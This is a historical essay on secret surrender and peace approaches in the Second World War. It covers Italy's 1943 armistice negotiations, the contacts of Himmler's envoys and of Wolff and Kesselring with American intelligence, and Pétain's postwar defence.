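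Eisenhower sent his chief of staff, General Walter Bedell Smith, and his intelligence chief, Brigadier Kenneth Strong, to Lisbon in civilian clothes. They met Castellano at 10 p.m. on 19 August and talked until 7 a.m. *The Surrender Preliminaries* recounts that Castellano had come to arrange for Italy to change sides, but Smith would discuss only surrender. Smith did read out a promise, which Roosevelt and Churchill had approved at a conference in Quebec, that the Allies would soften the terms in proportion to Italy's help against Germany.

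The Allies intended to announce the armistice five or six hours before their main landing. Castellano asked for two weeks' notice and the location of the landing, but the Allies refused both requests. Alexander later explained that they refused because they could land only three divisions, no further north than Salerno, and he was sure that the Italians would have put off their surrender had they known. He admitted that the Allied position involved a good deal of bluff.

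Castellano spoke only in general terms about the German army until he noticed that Strong's map already showed its positions accurately. He then gave detailed locations to prove his good faith. Strong could confirm that they were accurate, but he probably learned little from them. Smith and Strong found him sincere, though they wondered why he had no written authority. He also talked to them about honour while describing how the plotters against Mussolini had double-crossed one of their own, which probably didn't help his case.

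The Allies gave the Italian envoy, General Castellano, a radio and a code. If the radio failed, the Italian government could signal that it accepted the armistice terms by complaining, through the British minister at the Vatican, that the Allies were slow to send the names of prisoners captured in Sicily.

Castellano's cover protected him but delayed him by a week. The ambassador's ship was several days late. On Campbell's advice, he gave up the idea of flying home and took the train with the rest of the party on 23 August. He reached Rome on the 27th, one day before the Allies wanted an answer.

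### What Roatta and Guariglia did not know

General Mario Roatta, the army chief of staff, was responsible for defending Italy against the Allies. On 3 August he told the Germans that Italy was not thinking of changing course, and as far as he knew this was true. On 15 August, the day Castellano arrived in Madrid, Roatta met the German generals Alfred Jodl and Erwin Rommel in Bologna. He wanted to bring an Italian army home from France. Jodl asked whether the army would face the Brenner or southern Italy, and Roatta refused to answer. He heard about Castellano's mission only the next day, when Badoglio mentioned it at a council with the King.

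Roatta's ignorance probably made him more convincing, but it also led him to make requests that could have hurt the Allies. He had been urging the Germans to move divisions to southern Italy, and at Bologna he requested another for Sardinia. This partly suited his government, because German troops in the far south could not easily seize Rome. But it would also have put more of them in front of the Allied soldiers Badoglio hoped would rescue him. Hitler refused to reinforce the south for his own reasons.

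By the last week of August there was still no word from Castellano. Roatta wanted to send a second envoy, and so did General Giacomo Carboni, who ran military intelligence and commanded the main force defending Rome. Carboni hated Castellano and suspected him of wanting all the credit. They chose General Giacomo Zanussi, from Roatta's staff, who left on 24 August with a captured British general, Adrian Carton de Wiart, as his credentials. If the Germans stopped them, the two men could claim to be arranging an exchange of prisoners.

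Zanussi's mission was unnecessary, because on 22 August the Italian minister in Lisbon had informed Guariglia that Castellano had made contact and would soon report. Guariglia saw no need to tell Badoglio or Ambrosio. They had not told him about Zanussi, because they expected him to object to soldiers doing diplomats' work.

A second envoy made the Allies suspicious. They believed Roatta was pro-German, and Eisenhower's staff wondered whether Zanussi and Castellano represented rival factions. Smith had Zanussi flown to Algiers before he could do any damage. In his despatch, however, Alexander treats the sending of Zanussi and Carton de Wiart as proof that the Italian government was serious.

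The British had given Zanussi a longer surrender document, which included political and economic conditions and the words "surrender unconditionally". He tried to tell Castellano about it on 31 August, on their flight back to Rome after a meeting in Sicily, but Castellano regarded him as a rival and would not listen.

### The armistice and the wrong date

At that meeting, held at Cassibile, Castellano read out his government's conditions, which called for the Allies to land at least fifteen divisions north of Rome before anyone announced an armistice. Smith replied that if the Allies could land that many, they would not be offering an armistice. According to *The Italian Decision*, the Allies planned to land three to five divisions at first and have at most eight ashore after two weeks.

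The growing German force that made Badoglio hesitate also made his surrender more valuable to the Allies. Alexander feared a disaster if the Italian army fought beside the Germans. Eisenhower agreed to send an American airborne division to Rome to win the Italians over. Castellano might have gotten more if he had known how worried the Allies were, but Smith answered his threats with stronger ones.

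The King consented on 1 September, and Ambrosio radioed Italy's acceptance. Castellano returned to Cassibile the next day thinking he was there to plan joint operations. When he admitted he had no power to sign, the Allied officers walked out and left him in a tent for most of the day. Badoglio's authorisation arrived late in the afternoon of 3 September, and Castellano signed at a quarter past five.

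He read the longer document only then, and protested that Italy had no more than general promises that the Allies would soften it. Smith wrote a note to Badoglio that the extra clauses had "only a relative value" if Italy helped against the Germans. Badoglio had little besides this note to rely on if the Allies later decided that he had helped too little.

On 4 September Smith lowered his voice and told Castellano that the landing would take place within two weeks. Castellano reasoned that Smith would not have said two weeks if he had meant one. He wrote to Ambrosio that he expected the landing between the 10th and the 15th, possibly on the 12th. Ambrosio passed this estimate on to Badoglio as a firm date, according to *The Armistice*, but the Allies landed on the 9th.

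### Armies without orders

In August Ambrosio suggested sending the senior commanders written instructions on what to do in case of an armistice. Badoglio refused because he feared the Germans would find out. On 3 September he told the heads of the army, navy and air force that the King had decided to negotiate, but again refused to put anything in writing.

Roatta did more than his superiors. Between 2 and 5 September his couriers took an order called Memoria 44 to the generals under him. They had to read it, sign the last page as a receipt and burn the rest. It listed the passes, ports and German units they were to deal with if the Germans attacked or if he ordered it. Neither this order nor one that Ambrosio's headquarters issued on 6 September mentioned working with the Allies.

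Headquarters left its orders for the Balkans until last, because many Italian and German staffs there worked side by side and it thought it had until 12 September. The chief of staff of the army group there received his copy in Rome on the 8th, but bad weather then kept him from flying back.

The airborne landing failed for similar reasons. The plan required the Italians to hold five airfields, keep their anti-aircraft guns from firing, and provide 355 trucks and 23,000 rations. Roatta received it on 6 September and was astonished, because he thought troops able to do all this could have defended Rome by themselves. Carboni reported that his corps had ammunition for only twenty minutes of fire. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the American division, doubted that the Italians could silence enough of the guns. The Allies sent two officers to Rome at his urging on 7 September, supposedly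 to settle the details but really to judge whether the landing could work.

Carboni and Badoglio told the Americans that Italian forces could not support the planned airborne landing at Rome, and Eisenhower called it off on 8 September. Badoglio also tried to postpone the armistice. Eisenhower refused, threatened to publish the record of the negotiations, and announced the surrender that evening. Badoglio then had to confirm it on the radio. Time's *ITALY* quotes him telling Italian forces to stop fighting the Allies and to "oppose attack from any other quarter". He did not name the Germans, so if German troops asked for an Italian commander's weapons without using force, the commander had to decide for himself whether this was an attack.

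*The Dissolution* reports that the armistice surprised Kesselring, but that Hitler had been expecting a betrayal since July. On 17 August Hitler told one of his generals that he had clear proof of negotiations. He was right about the negotiations, though his proof was probably worthless, and headquarters finished revising ACHSE on 30 August. Badoglio's secrecy had therefore worked best on his own generals and on Kesselring, the German commander most willing to trust him. The secrecy was still useful, because Kesselring's trust had helped persuade Hitler to put off seizing Rome.

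The King and Badoglio fled to Brindisi, in the far south. When they arrived, the Germans controlled four-fifths of the country, according to *The Second Capitulation*. German troops disarmed most of the Italian army and sent hundreds of thousands of its soldiers to camps. On the Greek island of Cephalonia, the Italian garrison fought back, and the Germans shot many of the men who surrendered. Historians still disagree about how many died there.

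### Whether Badoglio could have acted sooner

The official history blames a "paralysis of will at the top". Alexander was less sympathetic in The London Gazette. He judged that the Italian general staff had coolly calculated that it was time to join the winners and hoped to do just enough fighting to claim a place among them. Zanussi told the Allies that Badoglio's slowness had given the Germans time to occupy the country. He and another officer had wanted to break with Germany immediately, without waiting for an agreement, because they thought the fighting would draw the Allies in. Rommel's private view lends this some support, since he believed he could not hold northern Italy against an invasion if he also had to fight the Italians.

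On the other hand, Hitler was already considering seizing Rome and the King barely a day after Badoglio took office. The Allies had no troops on the Italian mainland until 3 September, and they timed the Salerno landing by the moon and the supply of landing craft, so an earlier surrender would not have brought them to Rome any sooner. The government also had little to fight with. D'Ajeta told Campbell that the one good division near the capital had 88 shells for each gun.

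This is a strong defence of Badoglio's caution in August. Until Castellano returned on the 27th, Badoglio had no offer from the Allies except unconditional surrender. The defence is much weaker for September. Once the King had accepted the armistice, the Germans were going to find out within days whatever Badoglio did, and his commanders needed to know whose side they would be on. Roatta's couriers showed that orders could reach them. An order that mentioned the armistice would have been more dangerous to carry than Memoria 44, but Badoglio could at least have told the most senior generals in person.

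### Private insurance

D'Ajeta, Castellano and Zanussi all had Badoglio's approval, though they had little written proof of it. Their missions were state policy, so the government itself was hedging. Some of the people involved also seem to have been protecting their own interests.

Eden reported that d'Ajeta was terrified of visiting the British embassy and begged that his name never be mentioned. But d'Ajeta also asked that, if the British told the Americans, they let Sumner Welles know who had brought the message. Welles, the US under secretary of state, was godfather to one of d'Ajeta's children. D'Ajeta may have wanted to give his message more weight in Washington or to let a powerful friend know what he had done. After the war he used the mission to defend himself in purge proceedings.

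On the night of 6 September, with the armistice signed and the airborne plan in dispute, Ambrosio took a train to Turin. He later said he had gone to collect his diary and other compromising documents. He didn't return until the morning of the 8th, and his deputy would not make any basic decision without him. He may simply have trusted the date of 12 September and thought he had plenty of time.

Carboni's behaviour is the hardest to explain. His intelligence service had the secret radio, and on 6 September it received two Allied messages showing that the landing could come at any time from the 7th. He did not pass them on to Badoglio, Ambrosio or Roatta. He later claimed to have sent the Allies a memorandum repudiating the armistice, but the official history dismisses this as a fabrication. He could have been hedging toward the Germans, trying to ruin Castellano, or panicking at having to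 defend Rome.

The Allied telegrams cannot settle such questions because they record what the envoys said abroad, not what their superiors said to one another in Rome. The only records of Badoglio's meeting with his advisers on 1 September are memoirs that the participants wrote much later. The official history describes Badoglio's version as inexact, Carboni's as suspect and Castellano's as prejudiced in his own favour.

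## Wartime archives: German officials and the Western Allies, 1942 to 1945

Some senior German officials secretly approached the British and Americans while still serving Hitler. Unlike Badoglio's envoys, who were on state business, most of these officials acted for themselves or a few colleagues and risked execution. In January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill also publicly ruled out bargaining by announcing that they would accept only unconditional surrender.

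The best records come from the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, whose officers in neutral Sweden and Switzerland wrote down the offers as they heard them. The table's entries for Himmler are the least certain because they depend on what his go-betweens claimed.

| | Himmler, head of the SS and police | Schellenberg, his foreign intelligence chief | Kesselring, commander in Italy | Westphal and Blaskowitz, generals in the west | Wolff, SS and police chief in Italy |
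|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Autumn 1943, if he authorised it | Autumn 1943 | February 1945 | February 1945 | March 1945, perhaps earlier through others |
| State of the war | After Stalingrad and Italy's surrender | The same | Soviet troops on the Oder | The same | Americans just across the Rhine |
| Channel | His masseur | The masseur, later Swiss and Swedish negotiators | A German consul in Switzerland | The same consul | An Italian baron and Swiss intelligence officers |
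| Cover | Treatment for a bad back | Intelligence work | The consul's ordinary business | Still looking for one | An exchange of prisoners |
| Offer | To overthrow Hitler | To help Himmler do it | To surrender his army | To let the Allies through | To surrender the German forces in Italy |
| Proof of good faith | None in 1943 | Prisoner releases from late 1944 | None | None | Two valuable prisoners |
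| Demand | Peace in the west and a free hand in the east | The same | Unspecified concessions | To stay off the list of war criminals | Nothing for himself |
| Wartime result | The Allies refused | Refuge in Sweden | Hitler moved him to another front | No agreement | Surrender on 2 May 1945 |

### Himmler and the lawyer

Carl Langbehn, a Berlin lawyer, knew Heinrich Himmler because their daughters were at school together. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl Langbehn* describes him as a firm opponent of the Nazis from the mid-1930s, with contacts in military intelligence who enabled him to travel abroad. He and Johannes Popitz, the Prussian finance minister, hoped to exploit disagreements among the Nazi leaders. In August 1943 Langbehn arranged for Popitz to talk to Himmler, who gave little sign of what he thought. Spartacus Educational's *Carl Langbehn* quotes the historian Peter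 Hoffmann, who dates the talk to 26 August, just after Himmler had taken over the Interior Ministry.

Langbehn then went to Switzerland, and in September the Gestapo, part of Himmler's own police, arrested him. Waller (2002), in *Reichsführer Himmler Pitches Washington*, writes that Langbehn had talked to Allen Dulles, the OSS chief in Bern, at Himmler's request, and that the Gestapo found out from intercepted Allied messages. After the failed attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944, Himmler distanced himself from Langbehn, his old friend, and did what he could to speed up Langbehn's execution. The People's Court tried Langbehn, and he died at Plötzensee prison on 12 October 1944 (Holocaust Encyclopedia, *Attorney Carl Heinrich Langbehn*).

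Himmler's haste doesn't prove that he had sent Langbehn to Dulles. Even if he hadn't, he had almost as much reason to silence Langbehn, who could testify that Himmler had listened to Popitz without arresting him. Himmler may have seen Langbehn as a way to sound out the Americans, but Langbehn had his own aim of bringing down Hitler and thought he was using Himmler to do it.

### A masseur in Stockholm

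Himmler depended on Felix Kersten, a masseur, to relieve his stomach pains. In 1943 Kersten announced that he was moving to Stockholm and would either visit occasionally or not at all, and Himmler reluctantly agreed. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who tells this story in the introduction to *The Kersten Memoirs* (Kersten, 1994), plainly sides with Kersten. The move gave Kersten an innocent reason to travel between Germany and a neutral country.

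In October 1943 Kersten began treating Abram Hewitt, an OSS officer and friend of Roosevelt who was pretending to have a bad back. According to Waller, whose account follows Hewitt's report, Kersten said Himmler knew the war was lost and was prepared, on certain conditions, to overthrow Hitler. Himmler reportedly wanted a settlement that would leave something of Germany and let him keep fighting the Soviet Union, with Western help if possible. Kersten urged Hewitt to come to Germany and discuss this with Himmler. Walter Schellenberg, who ran foreign intelligence for Himmler, soon arrived in Stockholm to meet Hewitt.

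Kersten urged the Americans to be quick, saying that the Soviets had sent Hitler a peace proposal of their own. He also claimed that if the war became hopeless, Himmler planned to declare himself a communist and join the Russians. Kersten may have meant this as a threat, but it can't have made Himmler seem a more dependable ally.

Hewitt insisted that he did not represent his government and promised only to try to bring the offer to Roosevelt's attention. But he wanted to make the trip, because he thought it would show him how the Nazi leaders got on with one another and might even help him provoke a putsch. Calvin Hoover, who directed Scandinavian operations from Washington, later wrote that the OSS had never intended to deal with a government under Himmler. The Americans therefore had no plan to reward Himmler if he overthrew Hitler.

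Herschel Johnson, the American minister in Stockholm, called the contacts "extremely dangerous" and wanted Hewitt out of Sweden. Hewitt left on 2 February 1944. In March William Donovan, the head of the OSS, told Roosevelt that he had ruled out the trip to Germany, and Roosevelt did not pursue the offer.

The State Department had meanwhile kept the British and the Soviets generally informed about the talks. A leak from any of the three governments could have reached Hitler. Pravda had already reported in January on alleged British peace talks with the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop.

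### How much Himmler knew

Waller, a retired American intelligence officer, accepts that Kersten and Schellenberg spoke for Himmler, and dates Himmler's first thoughts of treason to mid-1942 or earlier. The historian Richard Breitman is more cautious, and calls the two men Himmler's "alleged peace emissaries" in the subtitle of his article (Breitman 1995, *A deal with the Nazi dictatorship?*). According to a summary of the article, Kersten's account conflicts with Schellenberg's.

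Kersten's memoirs also do not match Hewitt's report. Kersten wrote that he and Hewitt had informally agreed on a seven-point peace proposal, but Hewitt listed no such proposal in his December 1943 report.

Schellenberg later claimed that he had suggested peace talks to Himmler as early as August 1942. Paehler (2017), in *Schellenberg, Himmler, and the Quest for “Peace”*, questions this, noting that Germany was then close to the height of its power. Schellenberg had good reason to prefer an early date, because seeking peace only after the defeat at Stalingrad would have made him look frightened rather than principled.

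Paehler treats only two facts as uncontested. The first is that Schellenberg negotiated with Swiss and Swedish representatives from late 1944, and that the Germans released more than 20,000 concentration camp inmates during these talks. The second is that Himmler, after much prodding from Schellenberg, offered Eisenhower a conditional surrender in late April 1945.

This leaves open what Himmler knew in 1943. *The End of the “Final Solution”?* (1992) cites Schellenberg's postwar interrogations to support the view that Himmler broke with Hitler only in 1945. It describes them as a much better source than Schellenberg's memoirs. But Schellenberg was a prisoner during the interrogations, and he still had a reputation to protect.

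Some evidence of Himmler's interest did not come from either go-between. At the end of 1943 a pro-Nazi Swedish businessman reported a conversation with Himmler in Berlin. Himmler was apparently ready to send an army officer and a party official to ask the British what unconditional surrender meant. Harriman passed this on to Washington in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, along with the intended British reply that the term "requires no definition". Asking about terms is much less serious than offering to overthrow Hitler, but it suggests Himmler was curious about what he could get.

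Two more envoys flew to Istanbul on 18 May 1944, less than three weeks before the Normandy landings. Joel Brand, of the Jewish Rescue Committee in Budapest, brought an offer from Adolf Eichmann to spare about 800,000 Jews in Hungary in return for goods including 10,000 trucks, which the Germans would use only against the Soviets. His companion Andrea Gyorgy, also known as Bandi Grosz, was a smuggler who worked for several intelligence services. He claimed that his real task was to open peace talks with the West at the Soviet Union's expense. The British arrested both men and took them to Cairo for interrogation.

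Brand's mission may not have been a hedge. *The End of the “Final Solution”?* quotes Himmler's notes for a meeting with Hitler in December 1942, which mention releasing Jews for foreign currency, an idea Himmler opposed because he thought they were more valuable as hostages. Since he had already discussed ransom with Hitler, the offer to trade Jews for trucks may have seemed to him like ordinary business. Grosz's message would have been harder to explain, if Himmler really sent it.

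Most likely, Himmler let subordinates find out what the Allies might offer and avoided committing himself. That would still be hedging, but with very little risk to him. If Hitler heard about the talks, Himmler could say that his intelligence service had been trying to divide the enemy, and sacrifice the subordinates involved.

### Resisters who used the same channels

People who wanted to overthrow the Nazi regime on principle sometimes used the same contacts as Himmler's men. A memorandum by Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig and a leading conspirator, was typed in Stockholm on 20 May 1943. The Wallenberg Archive has a letter that the Swedish banker Jacob Wallenberg wrote to his brother Marcus the next day, and Marcus's notes of a June meeting with Desmond Morton, an adviser to Churchill. In August, Jacob asked Hewitt whether he would meet members of the German resistance. Two months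 later, a man from Jacob's business organisation urged Hewitt to see Kersten.

The resisters' timing helps to distinguish them from the hedgers. Hoffmann (2009) recounts in *The Question of Western Allied Co-operation with the German Anti-Nazi Conspiracy, 1938–1944* that German opponents of Hitler sought British help in 1938, before the war began. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain said they reminded him of the Jacobites, who had plotted to restore the exiled King James II. In the expected-value model, hedging makes sense only once the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, but these men risked their lives when Hitler looked secure.

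Timing is only a rough guide to motive, because some people joined the resistance late and may have wanted to save themselves as well as their country. The difference in aims is clearer. Goerdeler and his friends wanted to end the regime, while Himmler, according to Kersten, wanted to replace Hitler and keep the regime in power as long as possible.

The Americans could not always easily see this distinction. A conspirator and a frightened SS officer could both arrive in Stockholm offering to remove Hitler and asking for better terms. Langbehn was especially hard to classify because he belonged to the resistance and may also have carried messages for Himmler.

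### Generals who wanted an assurance

By February 1945 Soviet troops had reached the Oder, about 40 miles from Berlin. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, who had trusted Badoglio in 1943, now commanded the German army group in Italy. The CIA's *Memoranda for the President* reproduces Donovan's reports to Roosevelt, which show how Kesselring and other commanders began to consider surrender.

Their go-between was Alexander von Neurath, the German consul in Lugano, just inside Switzerland. Early in February he told Dulles that he had met Kesselring, as well as Karl Wolff, the senior SS and police officer in Italy, and Rudolf Rahn, the ambassador to Mussolini's remaining government in the north. Von Neurath thought Kesselring was not yet ready to come over to the Allies.

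A second report followed on 24 February. A German embassy official had come to Switzerland to change marks into francs for members of Kesselring's staff, apparently to protect their savings. He claimed that Kesselring would surrender and even fight Hitler if the Allies offered him enough in return. Kesselring supposedly feared that he would end up in the Alps under SS command, where he would die in a last stand or the SS would kill him for refusing to fight. While he stayed in Italy, he still had an army to offer. Donovan warned that the source's reliability was uncertain.

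Meanwhile von Neurath had gone to see his father near Stuttgart. On 10 February Kesselring telephoned and sent him to a secret meeting with General Siegfried Westphal, a chief of staff on the Western Front, and General Johannes Blaskowitz. They discussed opening the front to the Allies, but the two generals saw little point in it if the Allies would treat them as war criminals anyway, so they wanted a personal assurance that their names would stay off the list. They also wanted a justification for acting, such as helping to prevent needless destruction in Germany. This would have given them a respectable explanation to offer the Allies and other Germans after the war.

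Even with such an assurance, they might not have been able to open the front. Many of their soldiers came from eastern Germany and had lost their homes to the Soviet advance. Westphal said troops sometimes refused orders to retreat because they had a good position and might not find another. The SS would also have been an obstacle.

Dulles thought the idea had enough chance of success to deserve careful consideration. But on the day Donovan sent Roosevelt the report about Kesselring, a London newspaper printed a story that Kesselring had secretly offered to withdraw from Italy if he was assured he would not be treated as a war criminal. Dulles worried that Himmler might get rid of Kesselring because of the rumours.

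### Wolff's advance payment

Karl Wolff offered the Americans a concession before he asked for anything. On 3 March an Italian industrialist, Baron Luigi Parrilli, and two SS officers, Eugen Dollmann and Guido Zimmer, met one of Dulles's agents in Lugano. In *Operation Sunrise*, a sympathetic account named after the American code name for the talks, Halbrook (2006) writes that the Germans agreed to release two prisoners to prove their sincerity: Ferruccio Parri, a leader of the Italian partisans, and Antonio Usmiani, who had run an American spy network in Milan.

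SS men took Parri from prison in Verona and Usmiani from prison in Milan. Both assumed they were going to be shot. On 8 March they were with the Americans in Zurich, before Dulles had agreed to see Wolff. American troops had crossed the Rhine the day before.

Handing over the prisoners was much better proof of good faith than the troop positions Castellano had recited in Lisbon, because the Americans could check at once that they had the right men, and the Germans could not get them back. It also showed that Wolff could take people out of two prisons and over a guarded border. Wolff said that Parri was his most important hostage.

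According to the CIA documents, Wolff offered to do five more things:

- stop fighting the Italian partisans, apart from whatever pretence was necessary
- release several hundred Jews from a camp at Bolzano to Switzerland
- take responsibility for the safety of 350 British and American prisoners at Mantua
- free an Italian resister, known as Sogno Franci, if he could find him
- help Italian officers held in Germany to return home

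Wolff asked for nothing for himself, not even protection from prosecution. But all five services would give people reason to speak well of him later. He also had to give up less to provide them than he would to surrender. In early April Dulles was still reminding him of his promises to protect prisoners and limit his forces' actions against the partisans.

Wolff needed Kesselring, whose troops did most of the fighting. Kesselring had said he had kept his oath throughout a long career and was too old to change. Wolff hoped to persuade him that his duty to the German people came first. Before they could meet, Hitler put Kesselring in charge of the Western Front and would not let him return to Italy to pack.

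Wolff drove to Germany to find Kesselring, and reported that they first spoke 15 kilometres from the advancing Allies. Kesselring told him to go ahead with the surrender in Italy but would not surrender his own front, where he was surrounded by strangers he did not trust. His oath may still have bothered him, but he had also lost the staff and colleagues he could have safely talked to about surrendering.

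### Contact as part of the job

Wolff's police role gave him far better cover than any army commander had. He controlled the German police and border forces along the whole Italian-Swiss border, so he could let his own envoys through. When he and Dulles met again in Ascona on 19 March, Dulles pointed out that they could arrange some prisoner exchanges, which Wolff could use to explain his repeated trips to Switzerland if anyone asked.

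Wolff soon needed the excuse. While Wolff was in Germany, Himmler demanded to know why he had handed over a British agent called Tucker. Wolff replied that he was arranging a birthday present for Hitler, the return of his former adjutant Max Wünsche, whom the Allies had captured in Normandy. Himmler also accused Wolff of having been in Switzerland. Wolff said that a contact in Milan had promised to put him in touch with the Allies, and that Hitler had recently issued a secret order to seek any such contact.

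The answer was clever because Himmler could not easily object to the contact itself. Several of his other subordinates were making contacts too. Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who ran the security police under Himmler, had already telegraphed Wolff to keep away from the Allies because he might wreck Kaltenbrunner's own plans. Wilhelm Harster, Wolff's subordinate, had warned Kaltenbrunner that an approach in Switzerland was likely. Wolff believed Harster was only trying to hide Dollmann's activities. According to von Neurath, though, Himmler had given Harster a special assignment to contact the Allies in November 1944.

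Soldiers had fewer excuses for travel and meetings. Field Marshal Kesselring told von Neurath to wait before visiting Westphal because an immediate trip might arouse suspicion, and von Neurath later had to look for a routine reason for Westphal to come to Italy. No one on Kesselring's immediate staff seemed suitable to represent him in Switzerland. Wolff, by contrast, was able to meet the enemy's intelligence chief twice in two weeks. The OSS files may exaggerate the difference, since a spy was more likely than an infantry general to know how to reach another spy.

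Such offers became less valuable to the Allies as they advanced. In early April the head of Swiss intelligence asked Dulles whether he wanted to contact Schellenberg, apparently to discuss opening the western front while the Germans held the eastern one. According to Halbrook, Dulles replied that the western front was already open without Schellenberg's help.

### Who ran the risks

In most of these approaches, the go-between was in danger before the men he acted for. Von Neurath carried messages between generals who could deny having sent them, and Dulles judged that von Neurath's life was at stake. Brand and Grosz spent the summer of 1944 in British custody while Himmler and Eichmann kept their posts. Waller writes that Kersten and Schellenberg feared Himmler would sacrifice them as he had sacrificed Langbehn.

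An official can limit his danger this way only until the challenger wants to know whether he has real authority. In Zurich, Dulles at first refused to see anyone from the German party except Wolff, and Wolff's enemies could discover any trip he made. Wolff was also still a target for the Allies. Dulles hid a Czech radio operator known as "Little Wally" at Wolff's headquarters, and messages soon came from there begging the Allies to stop bombing it. One raid had missed it by 50 metres.

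On 1 April Himmler telephoned Wolff and forbade him to leave northern Italy. Himmler had discovered that Wolff had moved his family close to the Brenner Pass. He said he had moved them back to Austria, where he could take "better care" of them. Wolff concluded that Himmler was having him watched, and cancelled his next trip to Switzerland.

Another danger came from General Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who had replaced Kesselring in Italy. He had agreed that it was nonsense to go on fighting. Then an Englishman contacted one of his staff officers in Genoa and asked to discuss surrender. The Englishman knew about the talks in Switzerland and gave Dulles's name. Von Vietinghoff thought that someone had betrayed him. He drafted a letter telling the high command in Berlin that Wolff was in contact with the Allies, but Wolff, Rahn and his own chief of staff persuaded him not to send it.

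The CIA collection's editors presume that Himmler or Kaltenbrunner had sent the Englishman as a provocation. If so, he nearly succeeded without proving anything. Von Vietinghoff could protect himself by reporting Wolff, and the more he feared exposure, the more reason he had to report first.

On 13 April Himmler ordered Wolff to Berlin. Wolff instead sent a letter advising Himmler to come to Italy and surrender all of Germany through the contact Wolff had already made. Himmler telephoned repeatedly, and Wolff flew to Berlin on the 16th. Dulles thought that Himmler would either eliminate Wolff or use him to reach the Allies. Wolff saw Kaltenbrunner, Himmler and Hitler, and was back at his headquarters on the 19th.

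The report to Roosevelt does not record what Wolff told Hitler. Wolff said that in early February he had warned both Hitler and Himmler that the position in Italy was hopeless, and that neither had given him definite instructions. He could therefore present his talks as an attempt to help Germany, and the supposed secret order would have strengthened his case. Hitler may have believed him, or may have thought that a quarrel among the Allies was worth encouraging. This uncertainty also makes it harder to say how far Wolff was still hedging without Hitler's knowledge by late April.

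### Listening without making a deal

Allied policy ruled out terms, but American intelligence officers still listened to what Germans had to offer. Dulles reported after the Zurich meeting that he had "merely listened" and told Wolff that only unconditional surrender was possible. When two Allied generals joined the talks at Ascona, they introduced themselves as Dulles's advisers and gave no names. The Americans also heard from junior officers. In *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Johnson, who had wanted Hewitt sent home, reported in July 1944 that two SS officers had twice visited a radio monitor at the American legation in Stockholm.

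By listening to Wolff, the Allies gained prisoners, a map of what the Germans knew about the partisans and a chance of an early surrender, without promising anything in writing. Wolff had to hope that they would remember his help. Roosevelt had encouraged this kind of trust in a memorandum of January 1944, which Waller quotes. Roosevelt recalled that at the end of the American Civil War, General Lee wanted to discuss conditions for surrender, but Grant told him to rely on Grant's fairness. Lee surrendered, and Grant then let the Confederate officers take their horses home for the spring ploughing.

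But the policy did not reassure Stalin. The Americans and British told the Soviets about the approach on 11 March, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that Soviet officers take part. The Western Allies would admit them only to a later meeting at Allied headquarters in Caserta, in southern Italy. Michigan State University's *Operation Sunrise Crossword* reproduces the angry letters that followed. On 3 April Stalin claimed that Kesselring had agreed to let the Anglo-American armies through in exchange for easier terms. Roosevelt replied that there had been no negotiations and complained of "vile misrepresentations" by Stalin's informers.

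Stalin was wrong about the bargain with Kesselring, but he had some reason for suspicion, because several of the Germans who approached the West did hope to go on fighting the Soviets. He also complained that the Germans had used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the Soviet front. Roosevelt answered that only two had gone there, and that the last of the three had started moving around 25 February, more than two weeks before anyone had heard of a possible surrender. In fact, on 24 February Donovan had sent Roosevelt the report about Kesselring's readiness to surrender. But the talks with Wolff had not begun when the last division started moving, so they cannot explain the troop movements.

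Some Allied officers suspected that the quarrel was what the Germans wanted. General Lyman Lemnitzer, one of the two who had met Wolff at Ascona, warned Dulles on 11 April that Wolff might be working for Himmler. Lemnitzer thought that even Parri's release could be part of a plot, because German sources had told Swiss newspapers about it. He also doubted that Wolff had visited Kesselring. Dulles put the chance that Wolff was genuine at "at least 50 percent", even though Wolff had given up Parri, his most valuable prisoner.

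On 20 April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered Dulles to break off contact, partly because of the trouble with the Soviets and partly because they doubted that von Vietinghoff meant to surrender. According to Halbrook, Dulles was told in another message that the Joint Chiefs had no criticism of how he had "handled negotiations", although Roosevelt had told Stalin that there were no negotiations.

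Three days later Wolff arrived in Switzerland with an officer with full authority to act for von Vietinghoff, and Dulles had to refuse to see them. Swiss intelligence officers stayed in touch with the Germans. On the 26th the Allied chiefs changed their minds, but by then Wolff had gone back to Italy to keep his colleagues in line. His adjutant and von Vietinghoff's representative flew to Caserta and signed the surrender. It took effect on 2 May, six days before the general German surrender in Europe.

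Halbrook writes that nearly a million soldiers laid down their arms and that the surrender helped prevent a last stand in the Alps. But the Allies had begun a major offensive in Italy in April and the Germans were already retreating, so the fighting there might not have lasted much longer. On 2 April Wolff had asked for ten more days to hand over northern Italy. Dulles suspected that Wolff and his colleagues were waiting for Germany to fall into chaos so they could act with little danger to themselves or their families. The surrender came a month after Wolff's request, two days after Hitler killed himself.

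## What was said afterwards: purge trials and Venezuela in 2026

After the Second World War, many officials who had served the losing side claimed before courts and purge commissions that they had secretly helped the winners. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some Venezuelan officials kept their posts with American approval but, by contrast, deny having made a deal with Washington beforehand.

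### Pétain's defence

Marshal Philippe Pétain led the French government at Vichy, which collaborated with Germany. His trial for treason opened in Paris on 23 July 1945, when he was 89. He read out a statement and then mostly refused to answer questions. He said he had used his power as a shield for the French people, and had prepared the liberation by keeping France alive while General de Gaulle fought on from abroad.

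Pétain's defenders said he had shielded France, and they also argued that he had played a double game by dealing secretly with the Allies. They had some evidence. Louis Rougier, a philosopher, went to London in October 1940 with Pétain's knowledge and met Churchill. Rougier claimed that the two governments had reached a secret agreement. The British government acknowledged the talks in 1945 but denied that they had produced an agreement. The defenders also pointed to November 1942, when the Allies landed in French North Africa and Admiral François Darlan agreed to a ceasefire there. Pétain disowned Darlan in public, while an admiral at Vichy sent Darlan secret telegrams suggesting that Pétain privately approved. The telegrams are genuine, but they are short and ambiguous and were sent after the Allies had landed.

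The court sentenced Pétain to death by 14 votes to 13 but asked that, because of his age, he not be executed. De Gaulle commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

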